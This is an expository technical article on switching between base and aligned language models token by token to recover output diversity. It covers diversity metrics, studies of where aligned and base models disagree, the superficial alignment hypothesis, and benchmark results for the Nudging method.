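# Switching between base and aligned language models token by token to recover output diversity

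## Base models, aligned models and the idea of switching between them

Token-level switching generates text with two language models. The base model has learned only to continue text, while the aligned model has had further training in answering people's requests. At each step of an answer, a rule determines which model writes the next token, or piece of text. After alignment training, a model tends to give much the same answer each time it is asked the same open question. A base model's answers vary more, but many of them are bad. Switching aims to get the base model's variety while keeping quality close to the aligned model's.

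### How a language model writes

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. Given a prompt and whatever text already follows it, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A decoding program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product with one factor per token:

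P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for all the later ones. If an answer about holidays opens with "Maine", the rest will probably be about Maine.

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Temperature and top-p usually control the draw. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and one above 1 flattens the distribution. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to four destinations for a summer trip. At temperature 0.5 these become roughly 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. Top-p sampling at 0.9 instead drops the last destination and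 rescales the others to 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, sample at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9, which leaves most of the distribution in place and still keeps a base model coherent.

Two numbers describe how sure a model is at a given step. The top-1 probability is the probability of its likeliest token, here 0.4, and a low value means uncertainty. Entropy takes in the whole distribution:

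H = −Σ p log p

With natural logarithms, the four destinations have an entropy of 1.28. A model that puts a probability of 0.9 on one token and 0.05 on each of two others has an entropy of 0.39. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of options, about 3.6 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

Top-1 probability and entropy usually move together, but two distributions can have the same top-1 probability and very different entropies. Suppose one model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and another puts 0.5 on one token and 0.01 on each of fifty others. Both have a top-1 probability of 0.5, but the effective number of options, calculated from the entropy, is 2 for the first and about 14 for the second. A switching rule that uses only the top-1 probability would treat both cases the same way.

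### What alignment changes

A base model is a language model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Given a question, it may answer or it may continue with more questions, because text often does. Developers then usually add instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests paired with good responses, and preference training, which pushes the model toward responses that people prefer or that score highly under a reward model trained to imitate people's preferences. A model that has been through either or both of these stages is an aligned model. Here, as in *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024), "aligned" refers mainly to following instructions, not to conforming to human values more broadly.

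In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot experiment to measure the trade-off between diversity and quality. They compared Meta's Llama-3-8B, a base model, with its aligned counterpart, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They sampled ten answers from each model to each of a set of open-ended prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A classifier sorted each group of ten into clusters of equivalent answers, and a separate reward model scored every answer for quality.

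| Model | Distinct clusters among 10 answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (aligned) | 2.58 | 7.62 |

The base model gave about three times as many distinct answers, but its low quality score makes that diversity suspect. The scoring protocol comes from *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of prompts that should draw varied replies. It converts rewards to a scale from 1 to 10, and the base model averaged 1.28, so nearly all its answers scored close to the minimum. Some of the eight clusters must therefore be different ways of failing to answer.

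*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how varied models' outputs are when invalid ones don't count. It used programs, whose validity a computer can check, and sampled 32 from each model for each of 108 open-ended programming tasks written for the study. A program was valid if it ran without error and returned something on every test input. Two valid programs counted as different in meaning only if their outputs differed, and a pair of invalid programs added nothing to the score. By this measure, models with every kind of alignment training scored higher than base models. Among valid programs alone, however, preference-trained models produced more duplicates than models with instruction tuning only. Preference training therefore seems to narrow the range of good answers, but to make good answers so much more common that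 the overall score still rises. Raw cluster counts like those in the pilot show the narrowing but not the increase in good answers.

### Measuring diversity across a group of answers

All these figures describe the diversity of a group of answers to one prompt. Researchers distinguish lexical diversity, which is variation in wording, from semantic diversity, which is variation in meaning.

The simplest lexical measure is distinct-n. It counts the different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in the group and divides by the total number of n-grams. Ten identical answers with no internal repetition score 0.1. The trouble is length: common words recur in any long text, so the ratio falls as answers grow, even if nothing else changes. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, found two dialogue systems tied at 2.35 on this measure, although human raters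 judged the one with longer replies to be the more diverse. Their correction compares the number of distinct tokens, N, with the number one would expect in a text of C tokens drawn evenly from a vocabulary of size V:

EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

The corrected score ranked the two systems as the raters had.

Self-BLEU applies BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how much a text's n-grams overlap with those of reference texts, to a set of answers. It scores each answer using the others as references, then averages the scores. Low Self-BLEU means high diversity. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), Self-BLEU correlated only weakly with text length, while the ratio measures correlated strongly with it.

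Neither measure can distinguish a new idea from a new phrasing. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, asked crowd workers to write five replies to a prompt, each with different content, and then five rewordings of one of those replies. In one reworded set, all five replies tell a latecomer that nothing much had happened. Across three tasks, distinct-n had rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.57 with whether a set varied in content. A measure based on sentence embeddings reached 0.59 to 0.77, and human ratings reached 0.63 to 0.85.

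The same study also examined raising the temperature, the easiest remedy for answers that are too similar. Distinct-n followed temperature closely, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.91, while human diversity ratings followed it less closely. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes a text's form, not its content. They used models of GPT-2's generation, so the exact numbers may not hold for newer models, but the result is a reason to doubt that a higher temperature alone will bring back lost ideas.

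Most measures of diversity in meaning start from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Mean embedding distance is one minus the cosine similarity of two answers, averaged over all pairs. It is easy to compute, but it rises less and less as the number of distinct groups of answers grows. In a large sample that divides evenly into wholly dissimilar groups, the mean distance is about 0.5 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight.

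The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from measures of species diversity in ecology, gives 2, 4 and 8 for the same three samples. To compute it, one fills an n × n matrix K with the similarity of every answer to every other (each has similarity 1 with itself), finds the eigenvalues λ of K/n, and takes the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

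The score runs from 1, when all the answers are the same, to n, when they have nothing in common. Two answers with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, so they count as about 1.75 distinct answers. Nine identical answers and one that has nothing in common with them score only 1.38. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers variants that give such rare items more weight.

Both measures depend on what the embedding model treats as similar, so the choice of embedding model can change the conclusion. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared roughly 800 essays by people and 800 by language models on the same topics. With a semantic embedding, the Vendi scores were nearly tied, at 89.0 for people and 83.8 for the models. With an embedding trained on style, the scores were 3.3 for people and 1.57 for the models. Sometimes the choice affects only the size of the difference. *The Multilingual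 Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.857 between two answers from the same model and 0.657 between answers from two people. A different embedding model shrank this gap from 0.200 to 0.143, but it stayed positive in all 13 languages.

Embedding distance can also reflect differences in wording rather than substance. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, collected correct solutions to mathematics problems and had people judge which pairs used the same approach. Light rewording could make two solutions with the same approach measure further apart than two with different approaches, both in embedding distance and in n-grams.

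Counting equivalence clusters avoids the need for distances. In NoveltyBench, Zhang and colleagues treat two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore fall into one cluster. The count is easy to read, but it depends on a trained classifier that agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs, so a figure like 2.58 is fairly noisy. The count also doesn't measure quality, since an irrelevant answer can form a new cluster as easily as an excellent one.

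Semantic entropy also groups answers by meaning, but it then weighs each group by its probability. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, put two answers in the same group if each logically implies the other in the context of the question. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Ordinary entropy over the three strings is 0.94. Merging the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33. Their automatic test for mutual implication was right about 93% to 95% of the time on two question-answering datasets. On creative prompts, the method probably finds more meanings than a person would, because two stories that a reader would call the same will rarely imply each other sentence for sentence.

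None of these metrics, lexical or semantic, measure the quality of the answers. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) points out that a random collection of sentences can look diverse in both wording and content. A diversity score therefore means little without a quality score.

### The switching loop

The schemes differ in detail but share one loop:

1. Both models take the same prefix as input: the prompt plus everything written so far, whichever model wrote it.
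2. A router, which is a fixed rule or a small trained model, picks one of the two to write next.
3. The decoding program takes a token from the chosen model's distribution and appends it to the shared text.
4. The loop starts again with the longer prefix, and runs until the answer ends.

Wang and colleagues write the choice as a weighted sum,

P(next token) = w × P_base + (1 − w) × P_aligned

where w is always either 0 or 1. That is the difference from ensemble methods, which average the two distributions. Here each token comes wholly from one model. Many routers compare the top-1 probability or the entropy with a cut-off, the threshold γ, and others go by the kind of token that is due. In the worst case, every token costs a run of both models.

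A handoff is the point where one model stops and the other supplies the next token or word. For example, the aligned model might open an answer with "Sure! One place to consider is", the base model might supply "Duluth", and the aligned model might then take over again to finish the sentence politely. Each model continues the existing text without any record of which model wrote which part.

Switching models in the middle of a word can garble the word if the models have different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. One tokenizer might cut "Yellowstone" into "Yellow" and "stone", and another into "Yell" and "owstone". If the first model stops after "Yellow", the second has to continue from a break that its own tokenizer would not have made. Fei and colleagues therefore treat spaces as boundaries and accept a whole word from the incoming model, so "Sure," includes its comma.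 Wang and colleagues let the router act only when the last token has completed a word. They apply this rule even to a base model and its own aligned version, since the two can still differ over punctuation, special tokens and rare words.

The case for switching rests on the claim that alignment mainly changes stylistic tokens, which carry tone, format or the structure of an answer, such as "Sure", "However" or a line break. If alignment reduces diversity only at those few tokens, an aligned model could write them and leave a base model's variety of ideas intact. But if alignment also narrows the choice of names, objects, facts and plots, switching only at the stylistic tokens would not be enough to recover the lost diversity.

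## Token-by-token comparisons of where the two models disagree

The main evidence that alignment changes mostly stylistic tokens comes from running both models on the same text. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had an aligned model answer 1,000 prompts by greedy decoding, so every token was the one it ranked first. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's next token. They called the position unshifted if the base model also ranked that token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

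Lin and colleagues made this comparison for three pairs of models, each with about 7 billion parameters:

| Base model | Aligned model | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-7b-chat | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama-2-7b | Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-7b | Mistral-7b-Instruct | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

The base and aligned models had the same most likely token at roughly four in five positions. Llama-2-7b-chat, the only one of the three aligned models with both instruction tuning and preference training, differed most from its base model.

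Many of the shifted tokens set the tone or layout of an answer. "Thank", "Great" and "Of" (as in "Of course") were polite openings, "Here" and "1" started lists, and "However", "cannot" and "sorry" introduced warnings and refusals. "Rem", the first piece of "Remember", led into a closing reminder. The end-of-text marker also shifted often, so the base model would often have continued where the aligned model stopped. Tokens that stated facts mostly did not shift. In an answer about the smallest breed of dog, "Chihuahua" and most of the details about its weight and length were at unshifted positions.

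Lists of frequently shifted tokens overrepresent stylistic words, though, because "however" can shift in hundreds of answers, while the name of any one town or character appears in only a few. A thousand different names could each shift once and none would make the list. Even so, the lists include a few content words, such as "programming" and "individuals".

The disagreement shrinks as an answer goes on. Lin and colleagues found that the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, fell with position. Toward the end of an answer, the base model's probability for the aligned model's token could be close to 1. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also places most of the change at the start. In one of its examples, opening with "To find" changes the style of the whole answer. Such openings also lead to a step-by-step structure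 that makes answers correct more often, so a token that looks purely stylistic can affect the answer's substance.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Lin and colleagues presented their results as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) had proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They trained a 65-billion-parameter base model on just 1,000 example prompts and responses, with no preference training. On 300 test prompts, human raters rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

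*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) challenges the hypothesis, reporting that gains in style and format level off after about 100 training examples, while performance on mathematics and multi-step reasoning keeps improving with more. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) trace much of the dispute to undefined terms, including "knowledge" and "capabilities". They replace these terms with the length of the shortest program that, given access to a model's weights θ, scores at least δ on a task T.

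C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

On this reading, the hypothesis is that with access to a pretrained model, short programs can do many tasks that would otherwise need long ones. The researchers tested tasks in mathematics, translation and instruction following, and found that programs of 151 kilobytes could get strong results on some of them.

Both versions of the hypothesis allow alignment to reduce diversity. The score in the formula is the average quality of single outputs, so a program that always gives the same good answer scores as well as one that gives a hundred different good answers. A very short program can also eliminate variety, as greedy decoding does.

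### Uncertainty as a predictor of disagreement

Fei and colleagues used Lin and colleagues' method to test whether a base model's uncertainty shows where an aligned model would write something else. They compared Llama-2-70b, Gemma-2-27b and OLMo-7b with their aligned versions on 200 prompts each from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and just-eval-instruct (open-ended instructions). The aligned model again wrote the answers. They called a position alignment-related if the aligned model's top token ranked below third in the base model's distribution, the same criterion as for "shifted".

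For Llama-2-70b on the mathematics problems, the two models' top tokens differed at over 90% of the positions where the base model's top-1 probability was below 0.1. The top tokens matched more often as that probability rose. Positions where it was below 0.5 made up only 11% of all positions but included over 80% of the alignment-related ones. A router could therefore predict most of these disagreements from the base model alone.

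This pattern is partly arithmetic, because if no token has a probability above 0.1, at least ten tokens are in contention, and even a small change to the model can reorder them. Low confidence can also have different causes. A base model may split its probability between beginning with "Sure" and going straight to the answer, or it may split it among twenty towns to recommend. The top-1 probability doesn't distinguish these cases, and the spread over towns is the variety that switching is supposed to preserve. Mathematics problems leave few such choices of content open, so a cut-off that works well on them may switch to the aligned model for much more of the content when someone asks for a story.

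Fei and colleagues also tested whether a small aligned model could stand in for a large one. At alignment-related positions, they measured how often the large aligned model's top token was among the small one's top three:

| Aligned models compared | GSM8K | MMLU | Just-eval-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7b and 70b | 82.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-2, 2b and 27b | 87.6% | 58.2% | 59.6% |
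| OLMo, 1b and 7b | 38.0% | 42.7% | 46.9% |

These figures are the basis for Nudging, in which a small aligned model supplies the tokens wherever a large base model is uncertain. They support the method unevenly, since the OLMo models agreed less than half the time even when any of three tokens counted as a match.

### Scoring a model on text it did not write

In both studies, the base model continued an answer that it might never have started on its own. Suppose an aligned model recommends Maine for a summer trip and then describes Acadia National Park. Once "Acadia" is in the prefix, almost any model will continue with "National Park", and the later mentions of lighthouses and lobster are also fairly predictable. The comparison records at most one disagreement and dozens of agreements, even though the base model on its own might have recommended Duluth and given different details.

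Disagreement between the two models fades as a response goes on, which Lin and colleagues took as a further sign that alignment is superficial. Another possible explanation is that the early tokens settle the subject, structure and tone, which would make the models more likely to choose the same later tokens.

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) reversed the roles in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*. They had the base model write and checked which token the trained model would have ranked first. Their trained models had gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded when an automatic check confirms its answer. Across four pairs of models solving mathematics problems, the top tokens differed at 1% to 4% of positions. At these positions, the trained model's choice was nearly always among the base model's top five, and the base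 model's entropy was about 8 to 13 times higher than where the top tokens matched.

So letting the trained model write the text doesn't fully explain the sparse disagreement, at least for this kind of training. But neither design compares the range of answers each model gives when writing freely, which is what matters for diversity.

### Why agreement does not mean equal diversity

Rank comparisons also leave out how strongly a model favors its top token. In the earlier holiday example, the base model gives the four destinations probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If alignment changed these to 0.95, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, both models would rank the same destination first, so the position would count as unshifted. But the entropy would fall from 1.28 to 0.25, and ten samples would contain about 1.5 different destinations on average instead of about 3.5.

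Real models show the same pattern. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares base models with reinforcement-trained versions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure compares whole distributions and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions with no tokens in common. The destination example scores 0.20. At about 30% of the positions that scored above 0.1, the two models had the same top token. A rank comparison would have counted these positions as unshifted.

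The chain rule for entropy shows how much this can matter over a whole answer. For an answer Y to a prompt x,

H(Y | x) = Σₜ E[ H(Yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

The entropy of the whole answer is the sum of the entropies at each position, averaged over the prefixes the model itself would write. Dividing this sum by the answer's length and taking the exponential gives the branching factor. The formula doesn't include ranks.

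In a hypothetical 100-token answer, 95 tokens are certain and five are independent choices like the one between destinations. Under the base model, the five choices contribute 5 × 1.28 = 6.4 nats of entropy, equivalent to about 600 equally likely answers. Under the aligned model, they contribute about 1.2 nats, equivalent to between three and four. The aligned model has lost nearly all the diversity, even though the two models have the same top token at all 100 positions.

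A shifted position does not necessarily reduce diversity. If one model always opens with "Answer" and the other with "Sure", the opening counts as a shift in every answer, but neither opening adds any entropy.

Comparisons on fixed text also leave out the formula's average over the prefixes each model would write, weighted by probability. A single greedy answer from the aligned model supplies only one prefix per position, so even the base model's full distribution at every position of that answer would not be enough to calculate the entropy of the base model's own answers.

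The chain rule can also separate meaning from wording. If every answer belongs to exactly one meaning M, as it does in the groups used for semantic entropy, then

H(Y | x) = H(M | x) + H(Y | M, x)

A count of shifted tokens measures neither the variety of meanings, which is the first term, nor the variety of wordings for a given meaning, which is the second.

### Reasoning models and token swaps

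Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, depart from the trend that Lin and colleagues found. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's top tokens, as it wrote answers, with those of much smaller models. When the smaller model was a base model or an ordinary instruction-tuned one, the share of mismatches fell to about 0.2 early in the answer, then rose back to about 0.3 and stayed there. Mismatches clustered at the starts of sentences, on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively".

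"Wait" can begin a check that overturns the answer, even though these words look stylistic. Li and colleagues concluded that reasoning ability is less superficial than instruction following, because a longer prefix did not make the other models agree with the large reasoning model. Their comparison mixes the effects of training and size, since the smaller models had only 1.5 billion parameters. But size can't be the whole explanation, because a reasoning model of the same size stayed close to the large one throughout.

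How often the two models disagree also depends on the kind of training. *Sparse but Critical* found near-zero divergence at over 83% of positions after one form of reinforcement learning and at over 98% after a more constrained form. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, changed many more positions. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes reinforcement learning as changing models less than supervised fine-tuning or distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. The large model in Li and colleagues' study was distilled, which may help explain why its mismatches were much more common than those Akgül and colleagues found.

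Swapping tokens during generation tests whether the few disagreements matter. *Sparse but Critical* had the base model answer problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with the trained model supplying tokens where the two distributions differed most. Replacing fewer than 4% of tokens, about 38 per answer, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's level. Conversely, about 29 tokens from the base model were enough to lower the trained model's accuracy to 8%. Most of those base-model tokens were plausible, and often they would not have changed the meaning for a reader.

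Akgül and colleagues used greedy decoding and replaced the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two differed. Accuracy matched the trained model's exactly, but this follows from the design, because the procedure reproduces the trained model's own greedy answer. In a more informative test, they used the trained model's token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2, whether or not the top tokens differed. This affected 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. Accuracy matched the trained model's for one of the four pairs and improved on the base model's for the other three.

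Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured diversity as well as accuracy. Their decoder uses the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differ, and samples from the base model everywhere else. With Qwen3-4B, the trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens. The results below are for 120 AIME problems. An "opening" is the first 300 characters of an answer.

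| | Base model | Trained model | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 10.0% | 19.3% | 18.4% |
| Distinct openings among 16 answers | 15.6 | 3.2 | 9.7 |
| Distinct final answers among 16 | 9.42 | 7.98 | 8.82 |
| Problems solved at least once in 256 attempts | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The mixed answers keep most of the accuracy gain and recover about half of the lost variety in openings. This matters for the chain-rule argument because the decoder samples only at positions where both models rank the same token first, and elsewhere it takes the trained model's top token. The mixed answers are still more varied than the trained model's, so the two models can agree on the top token and still differ in diversity.

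Each problem has one right answer, so most of the distinct final answers are wrong. The number of problems solved in 256 attempts is a better guide to how useful the extra variety is. By that measure, the mixed decoder clearly beat the trained model, but its lead over the base model was within the range of chance. Choosing one model at random for each whole answer, in proportions that gave the same single-answer accuracy, solved only 61.5% of the problems, so the advantage came from mixing the models within an answer.

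Most of the tokens that the trained model supplied were ordinary content words. Zhang and colleagues classified 9,099 replacements in 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 of its attempts. Ordinary content words made up 74.7% of the replacements, while openings, pauses such as "Wait" and the prefix "Re" together made up only 2.6%. A router that used the trained model only for openings and pauses would therefore miss nearly all of these replacements. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the accuracy gain, and the later replacements added another 56%. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. However, many of the content words were paraphrases, and the experiment did not test which of them were necessary for the correct answers.

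## Benchmark tests of handing over when the base model is uncertain

A base model is usually uncertain at the positions where an aligned model would write something else, so its top-1 probability can be used to choose which model writes next. Nudging, by Fei and colleagues, uses this idea. A large base model writes most of the answer, and a small aligned model (the nudging model) supplies one word whenever the base model's top-1 probability falls below a threshold γ. The method was meant to save developers from aligning every large model separately, not to make answers more varied.

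### The Nudging algorithm

Each round has five steps:

1. The base model drafts the next stretch of the answer.
2. The program finds the first position in the draft where the base model's top-1 probability is below γ. It keeps the tokens before that position and discards the rest.
3. The nudging model receives the prompt and the answer so far, in its own chat format, and writes up to 16 tokens.
4. If the nudging model ends its text within those 16 tokens, the program adds all of them and stops. Otherwise it adds only the first word.
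5. The base model resumes from the longer text. The rounds continue until the answer ends or reaches 512 tokens.

The lookahead in step 4 lets the aligned model determine when the answer ends, which base models are bad at. One test question was how many slices of apple three siblings ate in total if the first ate one and each of the others ate one more than the one before. On its own, Llama-2-70b answered "1 + 1 + 1 = 3" and then began writing out the question again. With nudging, it worked through the siblings one at a time, got 6 and stopped.

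Taking a whole word from the aligned model instead of a single token also matters. On mathematics problems, the aligned Llama-2 model mostly opened with "Sure". If the program accepted only that token, the base model tended to turn it into "Surely", and the answer usually got worse.

In another example, 39 girls and four boys try out for a basketball team, 26 are called back, and the model has to work out how many didn't make it. On its own, Llama-2-70b answered 21 without showing any working. In the nudged run, the base model was uncertain at the start, so the nudging model, Llama-2-13b-chat, supplied "Sure, I'd". The base model continued in the same friendly tone until its confidence dropped again. The nudging model then supplied "So, let's", and the base model set out the calculation and reached the correct answer, 17. The nudging model's words contained no numbers, but they got the base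 model to show its working before it answered.

### Results on three model families

Fei and colleagues tested Nudging on 11 standard benchmarks covering mathematics, commonsense, symbolic puzzles and general knowledge, with up to 1,000 questions from each. The prompt gave no examples and asked the model to walk through its reasoning. All the models used greedy decoding. The threshold γ was 0.4 for Llama-2 and 0.3 for Gemma-2 and OLMo. Fei and colleagues chose these values because they gave the best results, which favors Nudging slightly, though scores stayed fairly steady for any γ between 0.2 and 0.5.

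The table gives average scores in percent. The large models have 70, 27 and 7 billion parameters, and the small ones have 7, 2 and 1 billion.

| Family | Large base | Small aligned | Large aligned | Large base, nudged by small aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 33.8 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemma-2 | 12.4 | 55.7 | 74.4 | 70.3 |
| OLMo | 28.9 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 40.8 |

In every family, the nudged model beat both of the models it combines and came close to the large aligned model. It slightly outscored the large aligned model in two families, Llama-2 and OLMo, but each win depends on one benchmark. For Llama-2, that benchmark is Coin Flip, which asks whether a coin is heads or tails up after several people have or haven't flipped it. The large aligned model often answered that the chance was 50% and scored 38.3, while the nudged model scored 57.4, not much better than guessing. Without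 Coin Flip, the large aligned model leads 58.6 to 57.9. For OLMo, the benchmark is a set of arithmetic problems on which the nudged model scored 71.1 and the large aligned model 32.8. Without it, the large aligned model leads 39.8 to 37.8.

The nudging model supplied about 10% of the tokens on most benchmarks, and about 5% for Gemma-2. On open-ended instructions, it supplied 15.7% for Llama-2, 5.5% for Gemma-2 and 17.9% for OLMo. GPT-4o rated the nudged models' answers to these instructions about as highly as the aligned models' answers on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and depth.

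A small share of tokens can have a large effect. In the token swaps by Zhang and colleagues, the few tokens from the trained model nearly doubled the average length of the base model's answers, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. The trained model's own answers averaged 6,504 tokens.

Fei and colleagues also compared switching between the two models with averaging their distributions at every token. On 200 questions per benchmark, Nudging's mean score was 58.0 for Llama-2, 70.9 for Gemma-2 and 42.0 for OLMo, while the averaging ensemble scored 48.0, 65.9 and 36.9. The ensemble used only each model's five most likely tokens, so averaging might have scored higher without that limit. With earlier computations stored for reuse, Llama-2-70b kept 87% of its normal speed under Nudging.

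### Separating alignment from ability

Fei and colleagues concluded that "alignment and core capabilities are largely separable". On this view, the base model supplies the knowledge and reasoning, and the aligned model supplies the manner of answering. The most striking evidence comes from a puzzle that asks the model to join the last letters of several words. The base Gemma-2-27b solved 6.7% of these puzzles and the aligned Gemma-2-2b solved 4.7%, but together they solved 86.0%. The aligned Gemma-2-27b solved 82.0%.

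But scores this low are a poor measure of ability. Gemma-2-27b also scored only 6.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its outputs suggest why. On an easier benchmark, it was asked how many of 43 apples a chef had used if 2 were left, and it wrote "Step 1: Step 2: Step 3:" and so on past Step 80 without giving an answer. On a GSM8K problem about sharing cherries, it listed so many planning questions that its solution, correct up to that point, broke off before the end. The grading lowered scores further because it took the last number in the text as the answer, so a base model that solved a problem and then invented another would usually be marked wrong.

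Giving the base model examples is a way to fix the form of its answers without a second model. Fei and colleagues tried this with a prompt from Lin and colleagues that contains three sample exchanges:

| Model | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27b, no examples | 6.7% |
| Gemma-2-27b, three examples | 70.2% |
| Gemma-2-27b, nudged by Gemma-2-2b | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-2b, aligned | 63.8% |
| Gemma-2-27b, aligned | 85.4% |

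Showing Gemma-2-27b three examples improved its mathematics score about 94% as much as nudging did. The base model could therefore already do most of this mathematics, which supports the separability claim. But it also means that the jump from 6.7% to 74.6% mostly measures how badly the base model responded to questions without examples. The examples also raised its score on the last-letter puzzle from 6.7% to 62.0%.

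Across all 11 benchmarks, Nudging still did better than the examples, by 57.9 to 46.6 for Llama-2, 70.3 to 59.8 for Gemma-2 and 40.8 to 16.2 for OLMo. Part of the gap arises because the examples were a single fixed prompt used for every task, which led OLMo, for instance, to refuse harmless questions as unsafe and score zero on Coin Flip. On open-ended instructions, where such a prompt fits better, the examples were slightly ahead for Llama-2 and Gemma-2.

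If the nudging model supplies only tone and format, the choice of aligned model shouldn't matter much. Fei and colleagues paired Gemma-2-27b with aligned models from other families, so their results can be used to check this. "Alone" is the nudging model's own score, and "nudged" is Gemma-2-27b's score with that model's help.

| Nudging model | GSM8K, alone | GSM8K, nudged | MMLU, alone | MMLU, nudged |
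|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7b, aligned | 14.1 | 43.3 | 49.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 25.5 | 65.3 | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| Gemma-2-2b, aligned | 63.8 | 74.6 | 57.5 | 66.8 |

On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the choice of nudging model made almost no difference. On GSM8K, a mathematics test, it made a difference of 31 points, and nudging models that were better at mathematics helped more. So separability holds well for knowledge but less well for reasoning. The weaker models contributed more than tone on GSM8K. They may have supplied wrong steps or just set out the working in less useful ways.

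A scaling study with the Gemma-2 family seems to suggest the opposite. Larger nudging models helped very little, while larger base models helped a lot. But even the smallest nudging model could solve 63.8% of the GSM8K problems by itself, so the study doesn't show what happens when the nudging model is bad at the task.

### Newer models and harder instructions

Nudging worked less well with Llama-3. When Llama-3-8b-instruct nudged Llama-3-70b, the pair scored 68.5% on GSM8K, below the 73.3% that the small model scored alone. On MMLU, the pair scored slightly higher than the small model, 66.2% to 64.9%. Fei and colleagues attribute this to Llama-3's post-training, which aimed to improve mathematics, coding and reasoning as well as the style of answers. On a harder mathematics benchmark, the small aligned model scored 51.9% without examples, while the large base model scored 41.4% with them.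 When post-training adds ability of this kind, letting the base model write most of the answer loses some of that ability.

How much of a stronger model's performance a base model can recover also seems to depend on how the stronger model was trained. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes a hybrid in which a base model writes the text and is steered on some tokens. The hybrid closed only about 20% of the gap between the base model and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. It closed substantially more of the gap for a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning.

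*To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) repeated the Nudging tests with nine newer models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9b, nudged by guide models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, solved 27% to 67% of a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, while the versions aligned by training solved 86% to 87%. Pairs in which one Qwen model nudged another did badly on all six benchmarks.

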